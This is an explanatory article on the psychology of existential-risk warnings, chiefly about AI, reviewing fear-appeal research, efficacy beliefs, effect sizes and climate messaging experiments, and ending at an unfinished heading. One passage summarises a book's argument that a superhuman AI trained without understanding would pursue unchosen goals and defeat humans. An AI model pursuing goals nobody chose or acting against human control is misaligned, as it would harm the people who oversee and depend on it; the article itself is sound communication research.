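# The psychological costs of existential risk messaging and its effects on action

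## What existential risk messages are and how their effects are measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists, campaigners and company executives have warned the public about each of them. Researchers in psychology and political science study whether people come to believe in the danger, whether they act on it, and how much distress the belief causes them. Much of the evidence comes from health campaigns and climate communication, while experiments on AI warnings are newer and fewer.

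The definition covers more than extinction because humanity could survive and still lose most of its future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Poll answers can therefore depend on whether a question asks about extinction alone or adds "severe disempowerment", since a person can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone but quite likely to leave humans permanently without power.

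### Forecasts, warnings and calls to act

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and a minority of much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Such an estimate is a forecast, which can prove too high or too low and doesn't require a response from the reader. "AI could kill everyone, including your children" is a warning, which omits the probability, focuses on the worst outcome and makes the danger personal. "Ask your representative to back a treaty against building it" is a call to act, which a campaigner could make without mentioning death.

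A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to adopt a recommended response. Many fear appeals also include reassurance, which Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) sort into two types in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. One type supports response efficacy, the belief that the recommended response would reduce the threat. Their example is a message describing the tetanus vaccine as the most effective way to prevent the disease. The other type supports self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the response, as when a message assures readers that they can easily lower their risk of a cyber-attack by logging out and using secure passwords.

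Extinction warnings do not fully fit the definition of a fear appeal that Bigsby and Albarracín use, in which the threat befalls those who do not follow the recommendation. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) include the same condition in *Appealing to Fear*. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever the neighbours do, but someone who signs a petition against dangerous AI has the same chance of dying from it as a neighbour who does not. A vaccine leaflet does not need to persuade readers that a group acting together can reduce the threat, but this belief, called collective efficacy, is the one that matters for extinction warnings. Results from health campaigns may therefore apply only partly to AI.

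### Public warnings about AI extinction since 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. The statement warns readers but does not include the second half of a fear appeal, a recommended response.

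*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, followed in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their argument starts with the fact that developers train AI systems without understanding in detail how the results work. Because training shapes behaviour only indirectly, they argue, a system far more capable than humans would probably pursue goals that nobody chose, and humans would lose any conflict with it. The "if" in the title is deliberate, and the last part of the book is more hopeful, citing the Cold War and damage to the ozone layer as crises that humanity handled.

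Their campaign has both parts of a fear appeal. On its page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers insist that the title is not hyperbole and call for an international treaty. They also cite humanity's retreat from the largest nuclear warheads as evidence that such treaties can work, which serves as response-efficacy information. Supporters pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 people make the same pledge, so nobody has to turn up to a small, ineffective march. By May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged.

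The third warning came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. On 22 October 2025 it released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement's list of concerns begins with economic obsolescence, includes lost freedoms and national security, and ends with extinction. Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the total had reached 71,390 by July 2026. Online video creators lead a separate pledge, Team Human's *Keep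 Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

The prohibition call drew 71,390 signatures, while the march drew 1,056 pledges. The difference in time and expense probably explains part of the gap, since signing takes a minute and marching takes a day plus the fare. But the prohibition call also had celebrity signatories and worldwide press coverage, so the two totals aren't enough to show that most concern disappears when action is more demanding.

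### Does fear motivate people or make them turn away?

Practitioners have disagreed for decades about whether frightening messages produce more action than mild ones. Some think they do, because frightened people look for protection and take the response the message offers. Others expect less action because fear also produces denial, fatigue and despair. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among the supporters of fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance among those who think them counterproductive. Psychologists have developed several competing theories of when fear should increase action and when it should reduce it.

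The pessimistic view combines avoidance, fatigue and despair, which would affect study results differently. The psychologists Janis and Feshbach described the classic forms of avoidance in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes their work as showing that anxious people stopped paying attention, became hostile to the communicator, or forgot the message and played down the threat. These responses should all appear as lower perceived risk. Fatigue is a weakening response to repeated messages, so an experiment that shows people one message once cannot detect it. Despair is the belief that nothing one could do would matter, with the loss of motivation that follows. It is harder to detect because a despairing person may fully accept the warning. Perceived risk then stays high while action falls, and the message would appear successful in a study that measured only belief.

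### Outcomes that studies and campaigners confuse

Whether a message "works" depends on which of at least eight outcomes one has in mind.

| Outcome | What a researcher might record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | The probability a person gives to AI causing extinction | Whether the person wants anything done |
| Policy support | Agreement with a treaty or a safety law | Whether the person would give up anything for it |
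| Salience | How important the issue is compared with prices, health or crime | Which policy the person prefers |
| Intention | A stated plan to write, donate, vote or march | Whether the person follows through |
| Costly action | Money given, calls made, a day spent marching | Whether it influences any decision |
| Short-lived fear | A rating of fear minutes after the message | Whether it is gone by evening |
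| Lasting distress | Ratings repeated over weeks or months | Whether the message caused it |
| Impaired functioning | Lost sleep, missed work, withdrawal from friends | Whether the message caused it |

There is less evidence about what people do than about their attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, and only one study measured behaviour. Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many got vaccinated. Across the other studies, fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions. Bigsby and Albarracín pool intentions with behaviour in their 158 group comparisons, only 19 of which come from samples that measured both. An "effect on behavioural outcomes" can therefore be largely an effect on what people said they would do.

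Policy support and salience are also easy to confuse. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event about the Yudkowsky and Soares book, using the wording of the 2023 statement, and 93% agreed with it before the event began. People can agree that AI risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above the cost of rent.

Researchers often don't measure fear itself. They asked participants how frightened they were in only 71 of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected. The other studies compared more and less frightening texts, so they provide evidence about the messages' effects, but fear is only the presumed cause.

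### Worry, anxiety disorder, burnout and despair

Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish between kinds of distress. Worry is repeated thought about something bad that might happen. It is ordinary, it may be in proportion to the danger, and people who worry can still do useful work. An anxiety disorder is a clinical diagnosis. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, difficulty controlling it, accompanying symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep, and significant distress or impairment. A poll answer of "very worried about AI" gives no information on most of these criteria.

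Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment caused by prolonged stress at work. Long hours under a bad manager can cause it in people who never think about extinction, so exhaustion in an AI safety researcher is weak evidence that the subject matter is the cause. Despair can involve little fear. Someone who has stopped trying may still be calm and sleep well, so a questionnaire about anxiety would not detect their despair.

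### What a survey experiment can establish

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and compare their answers. A researcher might recruit 1,000 adults, show half of them a paragraph about human extinction from AI and the other half a paragraph about gardening, then ask everyone the same question about a treaty. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in politics, temperament and prior worry, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to what they read.

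Kestin and Soares's study had no comparison group. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimated probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than from answering the same question twice or from sensing what the speaker hoped to hear, a pressure that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience also started with an unusually high median estimate of 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers.

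Researchers who randomly assign messages must still choose a comparison group. Bigsby and Albarracín included studies whose comparison group saw no message, a message without fear, or a weaker fear appeal. Comparing a warning with no message tests whether the warning has any effect, but a communicator who has already decided to speak needs to know whether a scarier warning works better than a milder one. Most survey experiments also question participants within minutes, so they can measure short-lived fear and stated support but provide little evidence about effects over the following month.

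### Reading d and r

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into common units. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose people who read a warning average 56 out of 100 in support for a treaty, people who read about gardening average 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then

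$$d = \frac{56 - 50}{20} = 0.3$$

Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, following McGraw and Wong, converts d to a probability by dividing it by the square root of 2 and looking up the result on the normal curve. For d = 0.3, the division gives 0.21, which corresponds to about a 58% chance that a random person who saw the message outscores a random person who did not. A message with no effect would give 50%. By comparison, the height difference between young American men and women has a d of about 2, and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time. An effect of 0.3 is not unusual for fear appeals. Bigsby and Albarracín report that earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found overall effects between 0.08 and 0.52.

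The 58% is not the share of people whom the message persuaded. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If a warning raised support by half a standard deviation in 80% of readers and lowered it by the same amount in the other 20%, d would still be close to 0.3. Researchers would need to analyze subgroups separately to find the minority whose support fell.

The correlation r runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures vary together. Squaring it gives the proportion of variance they share, so r = 0.3 means 9%. In Wuensch's table, if worry and political activity correlate at 0.3, the more worried of two random people would also be more politically active 60% of the time. An r of 0.3 is a stronger relationship than a d of 0.3, which corresponds to an r of only about 0.15 with groups of equal size.

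A correlation also does not show why two measures are related. If worried people campaign more, worry may have made them campaign, campaigning may have worried them by exposing them to more alarming news, or an interest in politics may have led to both. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a paragraph but not to spend years in dread, so studies of lasting distress have to rely heavily on correlations.

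## Deciding how frightening a message should be

A campaigner warning the public about AI has to choose between sentences like "AI could cause serious accidents" and "AI could kill your children". Which one works better depends on how people respond to fear. On a linear account, more fear makes a message more persuasive, so the campaigner should pick the second sentence. On an inverted-U account, fear motivates people up to a point, after which they turn away, so a moderately alarming message works best. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a third account, the extended parallel process model, in which the same fear can lead to action or avoidance depending on whether people think they can do anything about the danger.

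### The extended parallel process model

Witte built the model from older theories. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version of their 2000 review, describes the history of these theories. Psychologists in the 1950s treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people act to reduce, and expected moderate fear to persuade people most. Researchers gave up this theory in the 1970s because too few studies supported it. In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that people respond to a frightening message by managing the danger, their own fear, or both, but he could not say when each would happen. Protection motivation theory, which R. W. Rogers introduced in 1975, identified the beliefs that lead people to accept a recommendation but did not explain how fear appeals fail. Witte combined Leventhal's theory with Rogers's.

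Suppose a leaflet warns of skin cancer and recommends sunscreen. Under Witte's model, its readers go through these steps:

1. They appraise the threat, asking how bad skin cancer is (severity) and how likely they are to get it (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the rest of the leaflet.
2. If it seems both serious and relevant, they become frightened. The fear motivates them to appraise their efficacy, asking whether sunscreen prevents skin cancer (response efficacy) and whether they could manage to use it (self-efficacy).
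3. If they answer yes to both questions, they control the danger. They think about ways to lower their risk and usually adopt the recommendation.
4. If they answer no to either question, they see no point in trying to control the danger, so they control their fear instead.

Fear control takes much the same forms that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953. Witte calls them denial (deciding that skin cancer only happens to other people), defensive avoidance (refusing to think about it) and reactance (dismissing the leaflet out of anger at whoever wrote it).

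Severity and susceptibility add together in the model, as do the two kinds of efficacy, but threat and efficacy multiply, so the effect of a stronger threat depends on how much efficacy people perceive. A scarier leaflet should produce more sunscreen use among readers who trust sunscreen and more denial among readers who don't. When a message contains no efficacy information, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs. The one-sentence statement on AI extinction from 2023 recommended no response, so an AI researcher could more easily think of something to do about the danger than a bus driver could.

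Researchers now commonly base their studies on the model. Among the vaccination studies in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, almost three times as many relied on it as on protection motivation theory.

### Whether more fear persuades more

A study with only two levels of fear can't distinguish the linear account from the inverted U, because both imply that a moderate message beats a mild one. Researchers also use the labels inconsistently, so one team's "moderate" message may be another's "mild" one. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the 21 of their 248 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (d = -0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear helps up to some level, beyond which adding more neither helps nor hurts.

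The evidence for this plateau is thin. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from -0.34 to 0.24. Extra fear could therefore do about as much harm as the whole average benefit of fear appeals, or nearly as much good. Results also varied widely between samples. In one 1965 sample of 59 people who had been vaccinated before, the moderate message outperformed the frightening one by 2.58 standard deviations. The simple average of the other 20 samples is slightly positive, at about 0.06. It is unclear whether the most frightening messages scared people more than the moderate ones did, because few researchers checked.

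Allen and Witte looked for a U-shaped or inverted-U relation between fear and persuasion and found neither. But these results all come from comparing different people who saw different messages. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that tracked fear within the same person, where the relation was curved. Both findings could be true, because individuals may have levels of fear beyond which they become harder to persuade even if the population shows no inverted U on average. Too few within-person studies exist to say where those levels are.

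Only one of the campaigner's two sentences mentions killing. Messages explicitly mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples, and this made no reliable difference. That result is contrary to predictions from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against reminders of mortality.

### How much fear appeals persuade

Across all 127 articles and 27,372 participants, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

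The same messages had a much larger effect on fear. In the 71 samples that measured it, d was 1.00, so someone who saw the more frightening message would report more fear than someone in the comparison group about 76% of the time. Frightening people is evidently easier than persuading them, especially about road safety. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled experiments on drivers and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and reporting fear. Yet in Tannenbaum and colleagues' 27 driving-safety samples, the average persuasive effect was only d = 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

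Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Feature of the fear appeal | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
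| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |

The difference between severity and susceptibility matters more when one looks at behaviour alone. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that stressed both changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Most readers presumably know already that human extinction would be very bad, so telling them this does little to make it seem more severe. They may be less sure that it could happen in their lifetime.

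Frightening messages had a slightly larger effect in samples with more women, with d rising by about 0.03 for every additional ten percentage points. Allen and Witte had concluded that sex and other individual differences rarely matter, and a difference this small gives campaigners little reason to write separate messages for men and women.

These comparisons are between studies, and participants were not randomly assigned across the studies. Fear appeals that recommend a one-time action, such as a vaccination, may differ in many other ways from those that recommend a repeated one, such as regular exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for experiments that vary such features directly.

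They also looked for backfire, in which people who see the frightening message end up further from the recommended position than the comparison group. No condition they tested had an average effect reliably below zero, not even messages without efficacy statements. This counts against the claim that fear without reassurance is counterproductive, but supports the weaker claim that reassurance makes a fear appeal work better.

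### Why reviewers disagree about backfire

Allen and Witte's review of more than a hundred articles gives a similar estimate of persuasion. Stronger fear appeals correlated with more favourable attitudes (r = 0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15), equivalent to a d of between 0.2 and 0.3. They also increased denial, avoidance and reactance (r = 0.20). A message can therefore succeed by Tannenbaum and colleagues' standard while making more people defensive. Some of the dispute over whether fear appeals backfire comes from researchers counting different outcomes.

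Defensive reactions and acceptance of the recommendation had only a weak negative correlation (-0.18), so a defensive reaction was a poor predictor of whether someone would reject the recommendation.

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), people who saw a strong threat with weak efficacy information still moved further towards the recommendation than people who saw a weak threat. This fits poorly with Witte's own model, in which threat and efficacy multiply, so a strong threat should do little good when efficacy is low. The interaction between threat and efficacy was not statistically significant, though Allen and Witte suggest that there were too few studies to detect one. They nevertheless advise health professionals that strong fear appeals are effective only with equally strong efficacy messages. This advice goes beyond their results on persuasion, but it fits their results on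 defensiveness better, since strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok thought in *Threatening communication* (2013) that earlier reviewers had included studies that could not answer the question. They accepted only full factorial experiments that measured behaviour. In these experiments, researchers vary threat and efficacy independently, with one group for each of the four combinations of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Peters defended these criteria in a plain-language article on Sciencer (2016), arguing that lax selection explained why earlier reviews had reached conflicting conclusions.

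Six studies met both conditions. Threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat, d = 0.71 for efficacy). Witte's model requires this pattern, which Allen and Witte had failed to find.

Peters and colleagues' rule gives a cleaner test because it rules out unrelated differences between studies with efficacy statements and studies without them, but it leaves very little data. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, Peters and colleagues' overall estimate for fear appeals was d = 0.11, with a p-value of 0.22. Those figures imply a confidence interval from about -0.07 to 0.29, which just reaches Tannenbaum and colleagues' average. The review therefore leaves open whether fear appeals affect behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite it as finding negative effects, while Bigsby and Albarracín call the same result null.

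Advice about how frightening a message should be can also depend on the choice of statistical method. Tannenbaum's doctoral dissertation, from the same year as the article, analysed the same 248 samples and found that higher levels of fear made messages more effective, but the article found no such advantage. The dissertation used a fixed-effects analysis, which treats every study as an estimate of one true effect, while the article used a random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to vary from study to study. The second assumption is more plausible here, because about 85% of the variation between samples was beyond what chance would explain.

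Individual experiments disagree about whether a frightening message also needs to convince people that they can act effectively. In a 2000 study by Smalec and Klingle on getting help for bulimia, the fear appeal had an effect of -0.60 when the message implied that acting would be hard or useless and 1.40 when it was encouraging. The negative effect suggests that the discouraging message backfired, but each comparison involved only 22 people. In a 1987 exercise study by Wurtele and Maddux, with 40 people per comparison, the threat had its largest effect (1.42) when the message said nothing about whether people could act or whether acting would help. Someone could cite a single experiment to support either view, which is a good reason to prefer the pooled results.

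The argument resumed in 2018, when Kok and colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, wrote that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) lists seven published replies. In that paper's own experiment, adding information about coping to a threatening message did not significantly increase intentions, though there may have been too few participants to detect an increase.

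Both camps recommend including efficacy information, which tells people what they can do about the threat and that it works, so they disagree less about practice than about theory. They differ on whether a frightening message without this information is only less effective or does harm. The evidence so far is more consistent with it being less effective, at least for the average person and for outcomes other than defensiveness.

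### Which kind of reassurance helps

Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped all efficacy statements together, so their result does not show whether a writer should say "this works" or "you can do it". Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds. They excluded studies that measured only attitudes, which left 84 manuscripts with 19,736 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.31.

Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included information that the recommended action works, compared with 0.18 when they did not mention whether it works. Information that people can carry out the action made almost no difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). In a stricter comparison, limited to experiments that varied this information within the same study, messages with both kinds of information did no better than messages with only information that the action works. Bigsby and Albarracín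 conclude that writers should always include evidence that the recommended action works.

Self-efficacy may still be important. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, Wurtele and Maddux's exercise study, varied self-efficacy information on its own, so the comparison rests mainly on differences between studies. A sentence assuring people that they can do something may also fail to convince them. Bigsby and Albarracín's summary of earlier reviews includes a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of interventions that had changed people's beliefs about efficacy. The effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.38 when only perceived response efficacy rose, and 0.98 when perceived self-efficacy rose too. The interventions weren't limited to fear appeals, and each figure comes from only seven or eight studies. Still, the results suggest that raising people's self-efficacy helps, but that telling them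 "it's easy" often doesn't raise it.

In some studies, researchers wrote fear appeals that deliberately cast doubt on the recommended response, for instance by pointing out that people can catch HIV even when using a condom. The average effect of these appeals was still positive, at 0.23, and was not reliably different from that of messages with no efficacy information. On this evidence, which comes from only 17 comparisons, campaigners who admit that a proposed AI law might fail have little reason to expect the admission to turn readers against it.

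### From personal health to extinction

About four fifths of the samples in both reviews concerned health. Tannenbaum and colleagues' participants were 23 years old on average, and most samples consisted of university students. Researchers measured outcomes on the same day as the message in about 80% of samples and more than two weeks later in only 11%. The typical result therefore comes from students who read or watched one message about a personal risk and answered questions soon afterwards.

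A public campaign should probably expect a smaller effect than the one found in students. The average effect was 0.34 among university students and 0.14 in samples of the general population. The intervals overlap slightly, so Tannenbaum and colleagues do not count this as a reliable difference, but the lower figure is safer for planning.

Laboratory participants also have to look at the message, whereas a television viewer can change the channel. Allen and Witte raise this as an open problem. It affects the measurement of avoidance more than that of any other response, because the easiest way to avoid a frightening message is not to read it.

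The environment is the topic most similar to extinction in either review, because one person's response to an environmental threat mostly protects other people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment or society. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 for environmental messages, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín excluded attitudes, which may explain much of the gap between the two environmental figures, because a message can persuade people that pollution is bad without persuading them to do anything about it. An effect of 0.06 would mean that someone who saw the warning outscored someone who did not about 52% of the time.

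COVID-19 offers another partial comparison, because people who wear a mask or stay at home protect strangers as well as themselves. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022), women recruited from the community read one of several articles that differed in how threatening they were and how much efficacy they conveyed. The more threatening article made the virus seem more dangerous but did not increase intentions to follow the measures. Most participants had probably heard many such warnings by then and may have learned nothing new from another. The same could be true of people who have followed news about AI risk.

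None of this shows that extinction warnings fail. It does mean that the figure of 0.29 is a poor forecast for them.

### What efficacy means for AI regulation

Unlike wearing sunscreen, calling a legislator does not directly protect the person who does it, which makes each efficacy belief more complicated.

| Belief | Skin cancer | AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | I can put on sunscreen every morning | I can find my representative's number and explain what I want |
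| Response efficacy | Sunscreen lowers my risk | My call could affect the vote, and the law would reduce the danger |
| Collective efficacy | Not needed | Enough of us can act together to win rules that reduce the danger |

Self-efficacy is the easiest of these to provide, because a message can give the phone number, a short script and an estimate of how long the call will take. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, self-efficacy may also be the least useful of these when the message offers only a reassuring sentence.

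Response efficacy is harder, because the call reduces the danger only if four other things happen. The representative has to respond to calls, the law has to pass, companies have to comply, and developers in other countries have to accept similar limits. If a reader gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all four succeed is about 24% (0.7⁴). That figure doesn't account for how much one call contributes. If a message argues only that representatives respond to calls, readers have to judge the other three steps by what they already believe. The organisers of the march against superintelligence address a later step when they argue that past arms treaties worked.

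A person can also have high collective efficacy and still see no reason to act. They may be confident that a mass movement would win a treaty, and equally confident that their joining won't affect whether the movement grows or fails. Confidence in the group could even reduce participation if people decide that others will do enough. The march organisers' threshold of 100,000 pledges deals with part of this problem, but it does not give anyone a reason to believe that their own pledge will be decisive.

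All of this is inferred from theory. The meta-analyses by Tannenbaum and colleagues and by Bigsby and Albarracín coded messages for self-efficacy and response efficacy but did not test collective efficacy. If their results also hold for collective efficacy, the most valuable part of an AI warning is evidence that the proposed law or treaty would work. Campaigners are least able to prove this part and may be tempted to exaggerate it. An honest alternative is to recommend a step whose result would come sooner and is easier to check, such as a hearing or a reporting requirement, and to explain how it could lead to stronger rules.

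### Setting the level of fear

The warning has to be serious enough for people to consider the recommendation, so a bland message about "responsible innovation" might fail at the first step of Witte's model. But nobody has shown a reliable gain from adding fear beyond a moderate level. Extra fear is unpleasant and may make some people defensive, so the writer needs a reason to choose the more frightening of two drafts, such as a test in which it produced more action.

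The writer then has to choose how to describe the danger. Allen and Witte recommend vivid language and images to make a threat seem severe, and personal language to make it seem relevant. Personal language looks more useful for messages about extinction, provided the personal claim is true. Vivid images have less support. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, text-only fear appeals had an average effect of 0.36 and those with pictures or video 0.20, though the confidence intervals overlap.

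The choice of action probably matters as much as the wording. A request to make one call this week is more like the one-time behaviours that fear appeals have successfully encouraged than a request to "stay engaged" is. Many political campaigns need repeated effort, which a writer could divide into separate requests, each with its own deadline. Tannenbaum and colleagues propose research on this kind of reframing, so the idea is untested.

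Before publishing, the writer can test the message on a small group, measuring fear and defensiveness as well as persuasion. Allen and Witte describe two reasons a message might change nothing. If people show little fear or defensiveness, the threat probably failed to register, and the writer should make it more credible or relevant. If people are frightened and defensive, the threat registered but the efficacy information did not convince them, and a scarier message would probably make things worse. A writer who measured only support for regulation could not distinguish the two cases.

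*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists signs of each process. People controlling the danger look for information and form plans. People controlling their fear avoid the subject, minimise it or reject the message. After a warning about AI, the first group might ask what a bill contains or when the vote is. The second group might joke about killer robots, unsubscribe, or accuse the speaker of scaring people for money.

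Such signs are easy to misread. A person who minimises AI risk may have considered the arguments and found them weak, and a person who accuses the speaker of having a financial motive may be right. Biased reasoning does occur: in a 1992 experiment by Liberman and Chaiken on coffee and disease, people for whom the threat was relevant were more critical of the alarming evidence than of the reassuring evidence. But a campaigner who attributes all disagreement to fear will miss real weaknesses in the argument.

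Campaigners can use Witte's model to test whether dismissive replies come from fear control or disbelief. They could send the same warning to two randomly chosen groups and, for one group, add an easy action with good evidence that it helps. If that group replies with fewer jokes and accusations, fear control probably explains some of those from the other group. If both groups are equally dismissive, readers may not believe the danger is real, in which case more reassurance about what they can do will not change their minds.

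## Deciding which response to aim for, using climate experiments

In one of the largest experiments on climate messages, a dire text made people more willing to post about climate change but less willing to do a tedious task that paid for trees. A campaigner who compares two warnings by counting shares could therefore choose the one that makes people do less. To avoid this, the campaigner has to decide which response matters before choosing the wording.

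### One dire message, four responses

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Some interventions were short texts, such as a statement that 99% of climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet. Others were exercises, such as writing a letter for a young child to read in 2055.

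Participants in the dire intervention read about the consequences of climate change, including a warning that people who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". They also looked at pictures of the damage, and they rated their emotions before and after reading.

Afterwards the researchers measured four responses:

| Response | Measure | Largest gain from any intervention | Effect of the dire text |
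|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements rated from 0 to 100 | 2.3 points, from making the effects feel close to home | None on average |
| Policy support | Nine policies, including carbon taxes, rated from 0 to 100 | 2.6 points, from the letter to a child | None on average, but lower among doubters |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate tip on social media | 12.1%, from the dire text | Up 12.1% |
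| Effortful action | Pages completed in a tree-planting task, from 0 to 8 | None | Lower |

The dire text's effect on sharing was several times larger than any intervention's effect on belief or policy support. This doesn't show that people wanted to share gloomy messages, because everyone could post the same mild tip, which described cutting out meat and dairy for two meals a day as an easy way to fight climate change. The researchers also left out the third of participants who did not use social media.

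The dire text lowered policy support among many people who were simply unsure, as well as among committed sceptics. Vlasceanu and colleagues define sceptics as people whose initial belief was below 35 out of 100, but support fell among people with scores up to about 65. Average belief in the study was about 86, so most participants were above that range, which may be why the average shows no harm. A campaigner who tested the text only on committed supporters would miss its effect on the people they most needed to persuade.

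### Why people planted fewer trees

In the tree-planting task, each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. The researchers paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop whenever they liked. About half finished all eight pages. The task measures how much boredom people will put up with for a cause, so it is a better guide than a poll answer to action that takes effort, though the task is not itself a form of political action.

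Some members of the research team think the dire text made individual effort seem pointless. They write in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024) that personal actions can seem futile when the stakes are enormous, and that people then withdraw. But the experiment did not measure whether participants felt this way. The instructions also described planting trees to all participants as one of the best ways to combat climate change, so readers of the dire text had just received some reassurance that the task would help.

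Time is a simpler explanation. Participants expected the whole study to take about 15 minutes, and the tree task came after the other three measures. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest: the dire text, the letter to a child, an exercise on local climate disasters, and a flier that invited people to work together and came with 15 questions. Neither the letter nor the flier is gloomy, so futility cannot easily explain why they reduced planting.

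When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent on the interventions, five of the shorter ones appeared to increase tree planting, but some negative effects remained. This analysis was exploratory and used a statistical model to estimate what people would have done if a long exercise had taken no longer than a short one. A better test would give the control group an equally long and tiring task on an unrelated subject.

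A later American experiment also suggests that fatigue matters. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate*, offered participants several ways to take action in random order. The later an action appeared, the fewer people took it.

Sharing could also have made people less willing to help afterward, if they felt they had already done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that, within every group, people who were willing to share planted more trees than people who weren't, which they see as evidence against this idea. The evidence is fairly weak, because people who care more about the climate probably do more of both, which could hide a small drop in each person's effort after sharing.

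Time probably explains much of the fall in tree planting, and a sense of futility may have added to it. But time can't explain why the dire text lowered policy support among doubters, since moving a slider takes the same effort in either direction. The drop in policy support is therefore the better reason for caution about dire messages.

### Dire warnings and belief in a just world

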